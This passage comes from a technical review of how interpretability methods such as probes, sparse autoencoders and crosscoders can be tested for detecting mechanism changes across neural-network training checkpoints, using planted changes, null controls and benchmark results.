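Truong learned more from chimeras whose direction lay between A's and B's, because these actually mix the two networks. Let $t$ be 0 for A's direction and 1 for B's. As $t$ increased, with the magnitude fixed at A's, the final circuit stayed close to A's up to a threshold and then switched to B's. The threshold was between 0.24 and 0.44 for recipients (the A runs) with large weights, and between 0.64 and 0.89 for recipients with small weights.

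Truong concludes that the magnitude of the recipient's weights predicts how easily a donor can overwrite its circuit. However, Truong favoured pairs with very different magnitudes, so recipients with large weights would usually have had donors with small weights, and those donors were closer to grokking. The donor's progress towards grokking might explain the threshold just as well.

Pairs of chimeras from either side of a threshold would be useful for testing tracking methods. Truong located each threshold to within 1/64, so the two chimeras can start with very similar weights and still form different circuits. A method that detects only the sudden jump in weights would give the same result for both.

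The exchange in these experiments takes place before the network can generalise, so it doesn't replace one finished mechanism with another. Circuits that use different frequencies are also versions of the same Fourier algorithm, and the embedding's spectrum describes only part of a circuit.

Truong also followed 32 networks per task through ordinary training. No two of them had a similarity above 0.9. Truong compared each network's spectrum with its own final one and found that the circuits kept reorganising after test accuracy had risen. Half of this reorganisation was complete a median of 350 steps after the rise, and 90% was complete after a median of 1,250 to 1,850 steps. If an answer key listed the circuit as finished when test accuracy rose, a method that detected these later changes would seem to give false alarms.

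### Swapping programs without changing the answers

The strictest test would replace the network's program halfway through a series of checkpoints with a different program that gives the same answers. A tracking method could then succeed only by detecting the change inside the network. No published study appears to have done this, but the necessary parts already exist.

The permutation task is a good candidate because Sun and Toneva have trained networks to follow six different programs for it. The two programs in a swap have to agree on every list, which rules out at least one of the six. As described, the program that sorts the list and checks that neighbouring numbers all differ by the same amount would also accept ten identical numbers, since the differences are all zero. The program that sorts the list and checks that odd and even numbers alternate doesn't make this mistake. Neither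 does the one that counts how many numbers are smaller than each number and looks for repeats. Experimenters could swap the second sorting program for this counting program as follows:

1. Choose an architecture that can run either program, and decide which components will represent the sorted list and which will represent the counts.
2. Use strict interchange training to make a network follow the sorting program.
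3. At a set step, replace the sorting program in the training objective with the counting program, and continue to save checkpoints.
4. At every checkpoint, measure how well the network follows each program under interchange interventions.
5. From the last checkpoint before the swap, train a second copy that keeps the sorting program.

The computing time should be manageable. Gupta and colleagues usually needed one to eight hours on a single graphics processor to train each network. At that rate, 40 series with two rounds of training each would take 80 to 640 hours.

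Experimenters would also have to check that the answers stay the same. Sun and Toneva's networks were all at least 96% accurate, but two networks with 96% accuracy can still disagree on up to 8% of inputs. The test set needs many permutations, along with lists that are nearly permutations. Only about 0.04% of random lists of ten numbers from 1 to 10 are permutations, so a network that always answered no would be right on more than 99.9% of such lists.

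The swap may be gradual. After the objective changes, the network might follow both programs for a while, or neither, even if its answers stay correct. The measurements in step 4 would show this, and the answer key should then list when the swap starts and ends, rather than a single point in training. If the answers get worse during the swap, the series no longer tests whether a method can detect a change without relying on the outputs.

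A more serious difficulty is that the training constraint itself changes the network in detectable ways. Strict interchange training lets only the circuit's components affect the answer, so if the new program uses different components, some will start affecting the answer at the swap and others will stop. A tracking method could detect this without detecting anything about the algorithm. The change of objective will probably also cause unusually large weight updates, because the network had already learned to satisfy the old objective.

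Experimenters could reduce the first problem by assigning both programs to the same components as far as possible. They could also add a third kind of series, in which the network keeps the sorting program but has to move it to different components. The disturbance would be similar, but the only real change would be component turnover. A method that reported a new algorithm in these series would be responding to the disturbance or to the turnover.

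The test would be less artificial if it used algorithms that networks learn on their own. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* found that language models trained to keep track of a changing state consistently learn one of two algorithms. One combines the individual changes in groups. The other first rules out some of the possible final states by parity, meaning whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and then combines the changes as the first does. Experimenters could try to switch a network from one algorithm to the other. Both arise in ordinary training, which is evidence that they are realistic.

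### Series without a change of mechanism

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) used a null control to test methods for finding circuits. It shuffled parts of a network's weights, which disrupted the network's function but kept features such as the average size of its activations. A method that still finds a circuit in such a network probably also reports false components in ordinary ones. A null control for tracking must instead keep the mechanism and change other things.

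**Reparametrised weights** give the most certain control, because the network's function can't change. Testers can reparametrise every saved checkpoint after a set step by rotating its residual stream. The rotation preserves the function exactly in the InterpBench networks built from Tracr programs, which have no normalisation layers. Testers should rotate the checkpoints only after training has finished, because common optimisers such as Adam adjust each weight separately, and a network rotated during training would go on to learn differently.

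**A learning-rate restart** serves as a control because experimenters introduce many planted changes by starting a new stage of training. The learning rate determines how far the weights move at each step. Training usually lowers it over time, but a new stage often raises it again, so the weights move faster even if the data and the objective stay the same. If only the series with the planted change contained a restart, a method could pass the test by detecting the restart instead of the planted change. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore included a restart on unchanged data in an experiment that added and removed digits in stages.

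A restart may also clear the optimiser's record of past gradients. Truong tested whether this affected the chimeras by continuing their training with a cleared record, A's record or B's record. In every condition, the final circuit followed the direction in at least nine of the ten pairs.

Continued training on the same data shows how a method responds to ordinary drift. The best comparison is a forked run, in which experimenters train copies of one checkpoint that differ only in whether they get the planted change. Barez and colleagues note that copies made early in training may reach different solutions because of randomness alone, so experimenters should fork later.

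This control needs the most checking, because a mechanism can change even when the data doesn't. Singh and colleagues' networks switched from copying labels to memorising them, and Truong's circuits kept reorganising for more than 1,000 steps after they could generalise. Testers should wait until such changes end, then use interventions to confirm that the mechanism stays the same throughout the control.

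### Scoring a method

A tracking method scores a hit if it reports the change in a planted series, and a false alarm if it reports a change in a null series. A more sensitive method may produce more of both. For example, in a synthetic test from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), a modified crosscoder found more of the features that only one of two models had, but also produced more false positives.

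In an invented example, a method gets 16 hits in 20 planted series and 5 false alarms in 20 null series. Its hit rate $h$ is 80% and its false-alarm rate $f$ is 25%. Of its 21 alarms in the test, 16 (76%) are correct.

The method would probably be much less reliable on a real training run, where changes of mechanism may be rare. Suppose that researchers divide such runs into intervals as long as the test series, and that a share $\pi$ of the intervals contain a rebuilt mechanism. The share of alarms that are correct is then

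$$\frac{h\pi}{h\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

If a tenth of the intervals contain a rebuild, this is $0.08/(0.08 + 0.225)$, or about 26%. Out of 1,000 intervals, the method would correctly report 80 of the 100 rebuilds but also give 225 false alarms. The absence of an alarm would be more informative, since only 20 of the 695 intervals without one would contain a rebuild.

Twenty null series are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. With 5 false alarms in 20, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 11% to 47%. If the hit rate is 80%, between 16% and 44% of alarms on the real runs would be correct. Even a method with no false alarms in the test might not be reliable enough. A method with a true false-alarm rate of 14% would produce no false alarms in 20 null series about 5% of the time, and only 39% of its alarms on the real runs would be correct. Testers who want to show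 that most alarms are correct would therefore need many more null series than planted ones.

Testers also have to decide how close an alarm must be to the true date of a change to count as a hit. Suppose the objective changes at step 20,000 and the network adopts the new program between steps 20,600 and 22,000. An alarm at step 21,000 comes 1,000 steps after the objective changed, but it falls within the network's transition. Testers should measure the error from the transition, since the network had not yet adopted the new program at step 20,000. They should also record whether each alarm is early or late, because a method that is always 500 steps late is easier to correct than one whose errors vary in both directions.

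The allowed error can't be too large. If it covers a quarter of each series, a method that gives one alarm at a random time will score a hit about 25% of the time. Testers also can't expect a method to date a change more precisely than the checkpoints allow. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, it can at best identify the two checkpoints the change fell between.

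## What probes recover when the answer is known

Few researchers have tested probes on networks whose mechanism is known. The closest test is in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), which took a compiled network that counts the letter "a" in a string and fine-tuned it to count "b" instead. Later work has followed the same kind of change over much longer training.

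### A counter with a correction added

In some of the fine-tuning strings, the number of b's exceeded the number of a's by a constant, $q$. A network can get these strings right by continuing to count a's and adding $q$. If $q$ is 2, a network that does this correctly outputs 3 + 2 = 5 for a string with three a's and five b's. But it also outputs 5 for a string with three a's and one b, where the right answer is 1. Strings without the constant difference therefore show whether the network has learned to count b's.

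The table gives the share of strings for which the network counted the b's correctly after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

| Learning rate | Fine-tuning strings with the constant difference | Correct on test strings with it | Correct on test strings without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.1 | All | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | None | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.01 | All | 98.3% | 0.2% |
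| 0.001 | None | 1.2% | 27.2% |
| 0.001 | All | 94.3% | 2.2% |
| 0.0001 | None | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| 0.0001 | All | 98.3% | 0.2% |

When every fine-tuning string had the constant difference, the network took the shortcut at all four learning rates. With mixed data, the learning rate mattered more. At a rate of 0.01, the network still learned to count b's when 80% of the strings had the difference, but mostly failed when 90% did. At a rate of 0.001, it took the shortcut when only half of the strings had the difference.

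The network that trained at 0.01 on strings that all had the difference still attended to the a's, even though its answer matched the number of a's in only 4.2% of test strings without the difference. Its outputs alone would suggest that the old counter was gone. When Jain and colleagues removed a single weight from networks fine-tuned in this way, accuracy at counting a's rose by more than 60 percentage points. They had picked the weight whose removal should most reduce the error on the old task, but removing one weight couldn't have built a new counter, so the old one must have survived underneath a wrapper. They also checked that the pruned network gave a range of answers rather than one common count.

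The wrapper can be more complicated than adding $q$. At a learning rate of 0.1, 35.8% of the answers to strings without the difference matched the number of a's, which adding $q$ would never produce.

The old mechanism really was overwritten when the learning rate was 0.1 and the strings offered no shortcut. The network's attention pattern no longer looked like the compiled one, and further training on the old task at a low learning rate didn't restore the counter. At 0.01 without the shortcut, the network attended to both letters, and the same kind of retraining did restore the counter. Both networks counted b's almost perfectly, so comparing their outputs wouldn't show which one had kept the old mechanism. The evidence for survival is weaker here than in the pruning experiment, because attention to the a's shows only that an early step of the counter remained.

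The learning rate that separates the two outcomes varies by program. Jain and colleagues also compiled a network that sorts letters and reports the fifth largest, then fine-tuned it to report a different rank. Even a rate of 0.001 damaged the sorting step, and only 0.0001 preserved it.

### Probes on trained networks

Jain and colleagues examined the compiled networks through attention, activations and pruning, but ran no probes on them. Their probe results come from networks that learned to count through ordinary training, so nobody knows exactly what program the original weights implement. These networks were transformers with about 3 million parameters, trained on strings from a formal grammar. A marker at the start of each string specified which letter to count. In one version, the letter to count was "a" 99.9% of the time. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned that network to count b's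 in strings that always had one more b than a.

At the lowest learning rate, accuracy at counting a's fell from 100% to 2.3%. The network counted b's correctly in 99.9% of strings with the constant difference and in none of the others. A new linear probe could still read the number of a's from the network's activations, and its accuracy varied across layers much as it had before fine-tuning. The test strings lacked the constant difference, so the probe couldn't have read the number of b's and subtracted one. Removing 5 to 15 neurons also improved the network's counting of a's, which supports the probe's result. At higher learning rates, probe accuracy dropped.

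The most convincing check on the probe needed no change to the weights. In another version, the network had learned several markers for the same counting task. Two of them had appeared only with the letter "a", and fine-tuning used a different one. Afterwards, the network couldn't count a's when given the fine-tuning marker, but if b's had been common enough in pretraining, it counted a's perfectly when given either of the other two. The probe found the number of a's in the middle layers in both cases.

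Jain and colleagues also used "reverse fine-tuning", retraining the networks on the old task of counting a's. Networks that had often counted b's in pretraining recovered the old ability within 100 to 1,000 steps. Networks that had rarely counted b's took about 3,000 steps, and these were the ones with the clearest wrapper. A comparison network that had never learned to count a's took 4,500 steps and required a higher learning rate. The difference between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is modest and would be weak evidence for a surviving counter without the pruning and probe results.

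They repeated the experiment with 91-million-parameter language models that were trained on children's stories and then fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists. This time they also trained a model that had never seen a story with a twist, so they had good reference points for the probe. Probes on the fine-tuned models detected twists almost as well as before fine-tuning, and clearly better than probes on the model that had never seen any. In one comparison, a fine-tuned model and the model that had never seen twists both initially wrote them 12% of the time. After 300 steps of training on stories with twists, the fine-tuned model wrote them 69% of the time and the other model 44%. However, the probe tests only whether a model's activations distinguish stories with twists from stories without them, and a model could keep that ability but lose some of what it needs to write a twist.

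### How long the old representation lasts

These probes show a network's state after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) continued fine-tuning for far longer and found that the old representation eventually disappears.

Luo and colleagues' transformers learned a grammar in which one symbol expands into two, each of those into two more, and so on through four levels, producing 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions. The researchers deleted three of them and fine-tuned the network on text that used only the other three. Because the hidden symbols behind every string are known, they could test separately whether the network still produced the deleted expansions and whether it could still interpret them.

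The share of deleted rules in the network's output soon fell from a half to almost zero. For orders of magnitude more training steps, though, its activations still represented a deleted expansion as equivalent to the remaining ones, and it could still use text containing deleted expansions to predict what came next. This equivalence and the predictive ability then declined at about the same time, long after the share of deleted rules in the output had stopped changing. A linear probe for the hidden symbols gave the same result as Luo and colleagues' main measure, which compares activations directly.

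They explain the gap by how the weights move. The Adam optimiser makes steps of roughly the same size, set by the learning rate $\eta$. If the steps keep pointing the same way, the weights have moved a distance of about $\eta t$ after $t$ steps. If the steps are random, they partly cancel and the distance is about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time to cover a distance $D$ is then

$$t_{\text{directed}} \propto \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \propto \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2.$$

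Tripling the learning rate should make a directed change three times as fast and a random one nine times as fast. The behaviour disappeared at the rate expected of a directed change, while the representation decayed at the rate expected of a random one. Luo and colleagues also changed the training loss so that it stopped suppressing the deleted rules once they had become rare enough. The representation still decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression wasn't the cause. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values slowed the decay and could prevent it.

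This may partly explain why higher learning rates destroyed more of the old mechanism in the 2023 experiments, although the compiled networks used a different optimiser. It also complicates the answer key for a planted change. If experimenters delete rules at step 10,000, the network may stop using them almost at once but lose their representation much later. A probe that reports only the later event isn't wrong, so the key should give the training step for each event.

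The gap is smaller in more natural settings. In a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone, French output collapsed well before step 100, and the representation of French began to decay soon after. Until that decay began, the model recovered French immediately when it saw French text again. In two open models for writing code, Luo and colleagues found a similar gap only in some cases.

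### Strong and weak representations of the same kind of output

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of inferring a large change in a computation from a large change in its representation. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to report two features of lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

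To measure how strongly the last hidden layer represented a feature, they predicted the activations from the feature's value and calculated the share of variance explained,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert W f(x_i) - h(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h(x_i)\rVert^2},$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the feature's value on input $x_i$, $h(x_i)$ holds the activations with their average subtracted, and $W$ is the best linear prediction. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, which reviews these experiments. Both features were equally necessary for the task, and the network used both. Shifting the activations along either feature's direction changed the answer for that feature and left the other alone, and the hard feature needed a smaller shift.

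The easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was improving fastest on the hard one. A researcher who plotted this variance across checkpoints might report that the network was rebuilding its mechanism for the easy feature. Nothing in the outputs suggests this, but they can't rule out a change in the earlier layers.

Variance can mislead. Suppose one hidden unit is +3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and another is +1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The easy feature accounts for $9/(9+1)$, or 90%, of the variance. If training raises the first unit to ±5 and shrinks its outgoing weight to match, the easy feature's share rises to $25/26$, or 96%, while the outputs stay the same. A linear classifier would recover both features perfectly before and after. Probe accuracy is therefore less prone to this error than measures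 based on variance. However, a probe fitted to only a few examples might miss the weaker feature in a noisy network.

The gap between easy and hard features also depends on the order of learning. It narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first. Much of the remaining gap arose because a network can represent a hard feature in several ways that no linear map converts into one another. Two networks with different training histories can therefore produce the same outputs but weight features differently in their representations. The bias towards easy features isn't universal. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

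A linear probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, because random weights pass along much of the input. High probe accuracy at a checkpoint therefore doesn't show that the network has learned anything about the feature.

A probe can also fail completely on a working mechanism. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Every intermediate value is present, but no simple probe could read it. A trained network is unlikely to work this way, because such calculations are generally too slow for practical use. Still, the example shows that a failed probe can't prove that a variable is missing.

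### Fitting a probe once or at every checkpoint

Frozen and refitted probes respond differently to the kinds of change that a tracking method has to tell apart.

| What changes in the network | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Reparametrisation | Accuracy can fall, for example after a rotation | No change if a linear map recovers the old values |
| Component turnover | Accuracy falls if the new components write the variable in a different direction | Usually no change, if it reads a layer after both the old and new components |
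| Algorithm replacement | Accuracy falls if the new algorithm drops the variable or represents it differently | Accuracy falls only if the variable is no longer easy to work out from the activations |
| Wrapper | No change in layers before the wrapper | No change in layers before the wrapper |

The algorithm may have changed even if neither probe loses accuracy. Suppose a network that adds two digits stops computing the carry, but its activations still contain both digits as ordinary numbers. A refitted linear probe can still predict the carry by adding the digits itself and checking whether the sum exceeds 9.5, as it does for 7 and 8.

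Frozen probes failed within 1,500 steps in Dingeto's experiments, but some last much longer. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a probe that predicts a model's success on benchmark questions was trained at step 400,000 of one model's training and had an AUROC of about 0.74 when tested at step 2,627,000. Such a probe might last longer because some questions are harder than others for any checkpoint.

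Probe results also depend on the token position probed. *Represented but misread* found that post-training changed results little at the tokens of the text. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, probes did worse after post-training in four of six model families on at least one set of texts, even when each version of the model had its own fitted probe.

### Checking what the probe learned by itself

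The carry example raises the question of how much of a result comes from the probe rather than the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for one version of this problem. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict it, which the probe can do only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

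A linear probe trained to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the representations of the language model ELMo scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe was 0.1 point more accurate on the real task but much better able to memorise.

Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The same could happen between two checkpoints. If training made individual words harder to recognise, a probe's accuracy might fall even though the grammatical information hadn't changed. Running the control task at each checkpoint would help reveal this.

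*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that success on a control task with random labels may not come entirely from the probe. Random labels are easier to learn if the network represents word identity very clearly. The paper's own method scored 74.48% on such a task, which would make it look unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested that it was selective.

The best control depends on the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will produce a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main results beat this control, by an average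 of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

Another shortcut a probe can take is to read a value that the prompt already contains. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested probes on a task in which objects move between boxes, so the correct contents are known at every point. The probes recovered the initial contents with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but the current contents with 0.00 to 0.29. If the contents of most boxes in the test had never changed, the probes would have seemed to track the current contents.

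A control task with random labels wouldn't expose the problem in the carry example, because a linear probe that reads two digits can't memorise random labels for all 100 pairs. It would do badly on the control task, so its selectivity would be high. A better comparison is a network known to represent the digits without computing the carry, such as a compiled one. Even a probe that passes this comparison shows only that the variable is present and can be decoded. Testing whether the network uses the variable requires intervening on it.

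## What feature dictionaries recover when the answer is known

A feature dictionary has to find its variables without help, so testing one requires activations whose features are all known. InterpBench's networks have too few features for this, and most tests of dictionaries don't use a network. Instead, researchers choose a set of feature directions, generate artificial activations by adding up a few of them at a time, and count how many directions the dictionary finds.

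### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

In symbols, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation $x$ into coefficients $z$ and a reconstruction $\hat x$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most coefficients to zero, and $d_j$ is the direction that the dictionary has learned for feature $j$. The original design minimises the average of

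$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j,$$

so using a feature has a price, set by $\lambda$. Newer designs limit the number of active features in other ways. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients for each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns the cut-offs below which coefficients become zero. Matryoshka dictionaries must also reconstruct the activation from their first few features alone, which encourages them to put common features first.

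Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested these four newer designs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and activated about 20 of them at a time. They measured how well a dictionary had recovered a true feature $f_i$ by its cosine similarity to the closest learned direction,

$$\text{recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{f_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert},$$

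which is 1 if some learned direction matches the feature exactly. Every dictionary had room for exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, a head start that nobody could give a dictionary for a real network.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. In a more realistic setting, the most common features were active in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in this setting, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. The features they recovered were almost entirely the most common ones.

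A rough calculation shows how a dictionary can reconstruct activations without finding the true features. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the best multiple of that direction removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. If ten such steps each removed 12% of what was left, they would explain $1 - 0.88^{10}$, or 72%, of the squared length without using any true features. An SAE can't follow this procedure because it has to choose all its features at once, but it can adjust its directions during training.

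The results for rare features matter most for tracking. If a network acquires a mechanism that operates on one input in 100,000, a dictionary fitted to the next checkpoint will probably miss it, and the dictionary's explained variance will not show that anything is missing.

### Random dictionaries on real models

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with versions whose training was restricted, using activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One version had fixed random directions and trained only its encoder. Another had a fixed random encoder, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. In a third, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

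The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries on a middle layer of Gemma. Sparse probing measures how accurately the single most useful feature classifies texts, for example by sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing replaces feature values for one word with those for another. If the words are "Paris" and "Tokyo", a good edit changes the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its output for the language spoken there as French.

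| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single handicapped dictionary matches the trained one on every measure, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the handicapped dictionaries match the trained ones is too strong. The handicapped version that does best at sparse probing has fixed directions, and it does much worse than the trained one at causal editing. Across all their models and designs, the trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in 30 of 30 comparisons, and they did significantly better in 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each condition had only three random seeds, so real differences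 could easily have gone undetected in the remaining comparisons.

The third handicap also restricts the dictionaries less than it seems to. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, 0.6 is far above chance, so these dictionaries could have learned a good deal about the true features. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers this maximum similarity from 0.6 to about 0.31. The dictionaries still did fairly well under the tighter limit, although their scores fell from 0.73 to 0.68 on causal editing and from 0.66 to 0.64 on sparse probing.

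A dictionary can get respectable scores on these tests even when its directions or its encoder are random, so the scores don't show that it has found the model's features. Language models also gave plausible labels, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities", to many features of these partly random dictionaries. A researcher who finds a feature with a sensible label at one checkpoint and not at the next therefore has only weak evidence that the network has changed.

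### More realistic artificial data

Unlike the features in the first artificial test, real features aren't independent of one another. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger artificial data set with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 features are active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies. In a hierarchy, a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" can't be active together. The standard dictionary has only 4,096 features because, as far as anyone can tell, dictionaries for language models are also always too small to hold every feature.

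The benchmark pairs each learned direction with a different true feature and averages the similarities of the pairs. This is stricter than matching each true feature to its closest learned direction, because several true features can't share one learned direction. A second score, F1, measures whether a learned feature is active on the right inputs. It is 1 if the learned feature is active on exactly the same inputs as the true one.

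Matryoshka dictionaries did best on both scores, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the same activations with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. A probe is therefore the better choice when a researcher already knows which variable to follow across checkpoints. Dictionaries remain useful for finding variables that nobody has thought of.

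Matching pursuit dictionaries showed the opposite pattern. They choose one feature at a time and subtract it before choosing the next, much like the rough calculation above. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, these dictionaries explained more of the variance but recovered the true features less well, because they were exploiting the overlaps between directions.

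Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. Its activations are sums of fixed directions, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a language model. Passing is weaker evidence that a design will work on one. TopK had the best recovery in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, and again when they ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, but on Gemma the handicapped versions of TopK remained competitive with the trained one.

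### Which standard scores track recovery

Artificial data can also show which of the usual scores are worth reporting for a real model. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six scores from SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for SAEs. Three of them could be adapted to SynthSAEBench. Chanin calculated these for 35 trained dictionaries of five designs and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking by true recovery. The comparison also included three dictionaries with randomised or shuffled weights, and an "oracle" that contained 4,096 of the true features and activated them perfectly.

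| Score | What it measures | Rank correlation with true recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a few features predict whether a true feature is active | +0.70 with one feature, +0.76 with four, +0.49 with 16 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting features harms the intended probe more than related probes | −0.03 when deleting 10 features, +0.60 when deleting 500 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting features removes a bias planted in a probe | +0.65 when deleting 10 features, −0.64 when deleting 500 |

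Only sparse probing tracks recovery at every setting, but it stops distinguishing between good dictionaries. With 16 features, almost every dictionary scored above 0.99, although true recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Spurious correlation removal has a more basic fault, which is that 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries scored higher than the oracle, a perfect dictionary, at the standard setting of 10 features. When the test deleted 500 features on Gemma, the perturbation and bias-removal scores got worse as the dictionaries trained.

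Two other scores, causal editing and the quality of automatic labels, require real language, so nobody can check them on this artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues' near-random dictionaries came closest to the trained ones on these two scores.

Noise limits all of these comparisons. Chanin estimates that scores from two single runs of SAEBench's sparse probing with one feature must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. In the Gemma results above, the trained dictionary and the best handicapped baseline differed by 0.03. Those scores are averages over three seeds, so they are less noisy than single runs, but the gap is still small enough that the metric may have been too imprecise to show a real advantage.

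Chanin also trained four very similar Matryoshka dictionaries, each with three seeds. Only seven of 34 measurements could distinguish differences between the variants from the effects of the seed. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which is a poor guide to whether a dictionary found the right features. Dictionaries from neighbouring checkpoints will probably be similar too, so comparisons between them may have the same problem.

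### From one checkpoint to two

Matching features between separately trained dictionaries can show changes that never happened. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features are shared between dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds. If a researcher trained a dictionary with a new seed at each checkpoint, about 70% of features could seem to appear or disappear even if the network hadn't changed.

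Using the same seed throughout would make the dictionaries look more alike, but possibly only because they started in the same place. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' runs, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, close to its final 0.86, while most learned directions had barely moved from their random starting points. Whether or not the seed is shared, the researcher needs a baseline from several dictionaries fitted to one checkpoint.

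Crosscoders avoid the matching step by learning one set of features for several checkpoints together. Each feature $i$ has a single activation $f_i(x)$ for a given text $x$, but a separate direction $d_i^m$ for each checkpoint $m$. The original version minimises the average of

$$\sum_m \lVert x^m - \hat x^m\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_m \lVert d_i^m\rVert,$$

where $x^m$ is the activation at checkpoint $m$ and $\hat x^m$ is its reconstruction. If a feature is useless at one checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its direction there towards zero. With two checkpoints, A and B, researchers can therefore sort features by the relative decoder norm,

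$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 means that both checkpoints use the feature about equally. A value near 1 means that the feature is exclusive to A, and a value near 0 means that it is exclusive to B. If A is the earlier checkpoint, a feature with a value near 1 looks like one that training removed, and a feature with a value near 0 looks like one that training added.

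### Toy models with known differences

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this sorting in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, which they present as preliminary work. They generated artificial activations for a pair of models, with some features common to both and others exclusive to one. The crosscoder reproduced the three expected groups of features, near 0, 0.5 and 1.

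How well the dictionary represented the exclusive features depended on how many learnable features it had for each true one. With 4,096 learnable features for 450 true ones, shared and exclusive features were active about equally often. With 1,024 learnable features for 700 true ones, the exclusive features were active more often than the shared ones, which suggests that each exclusive feature represented several concepts.

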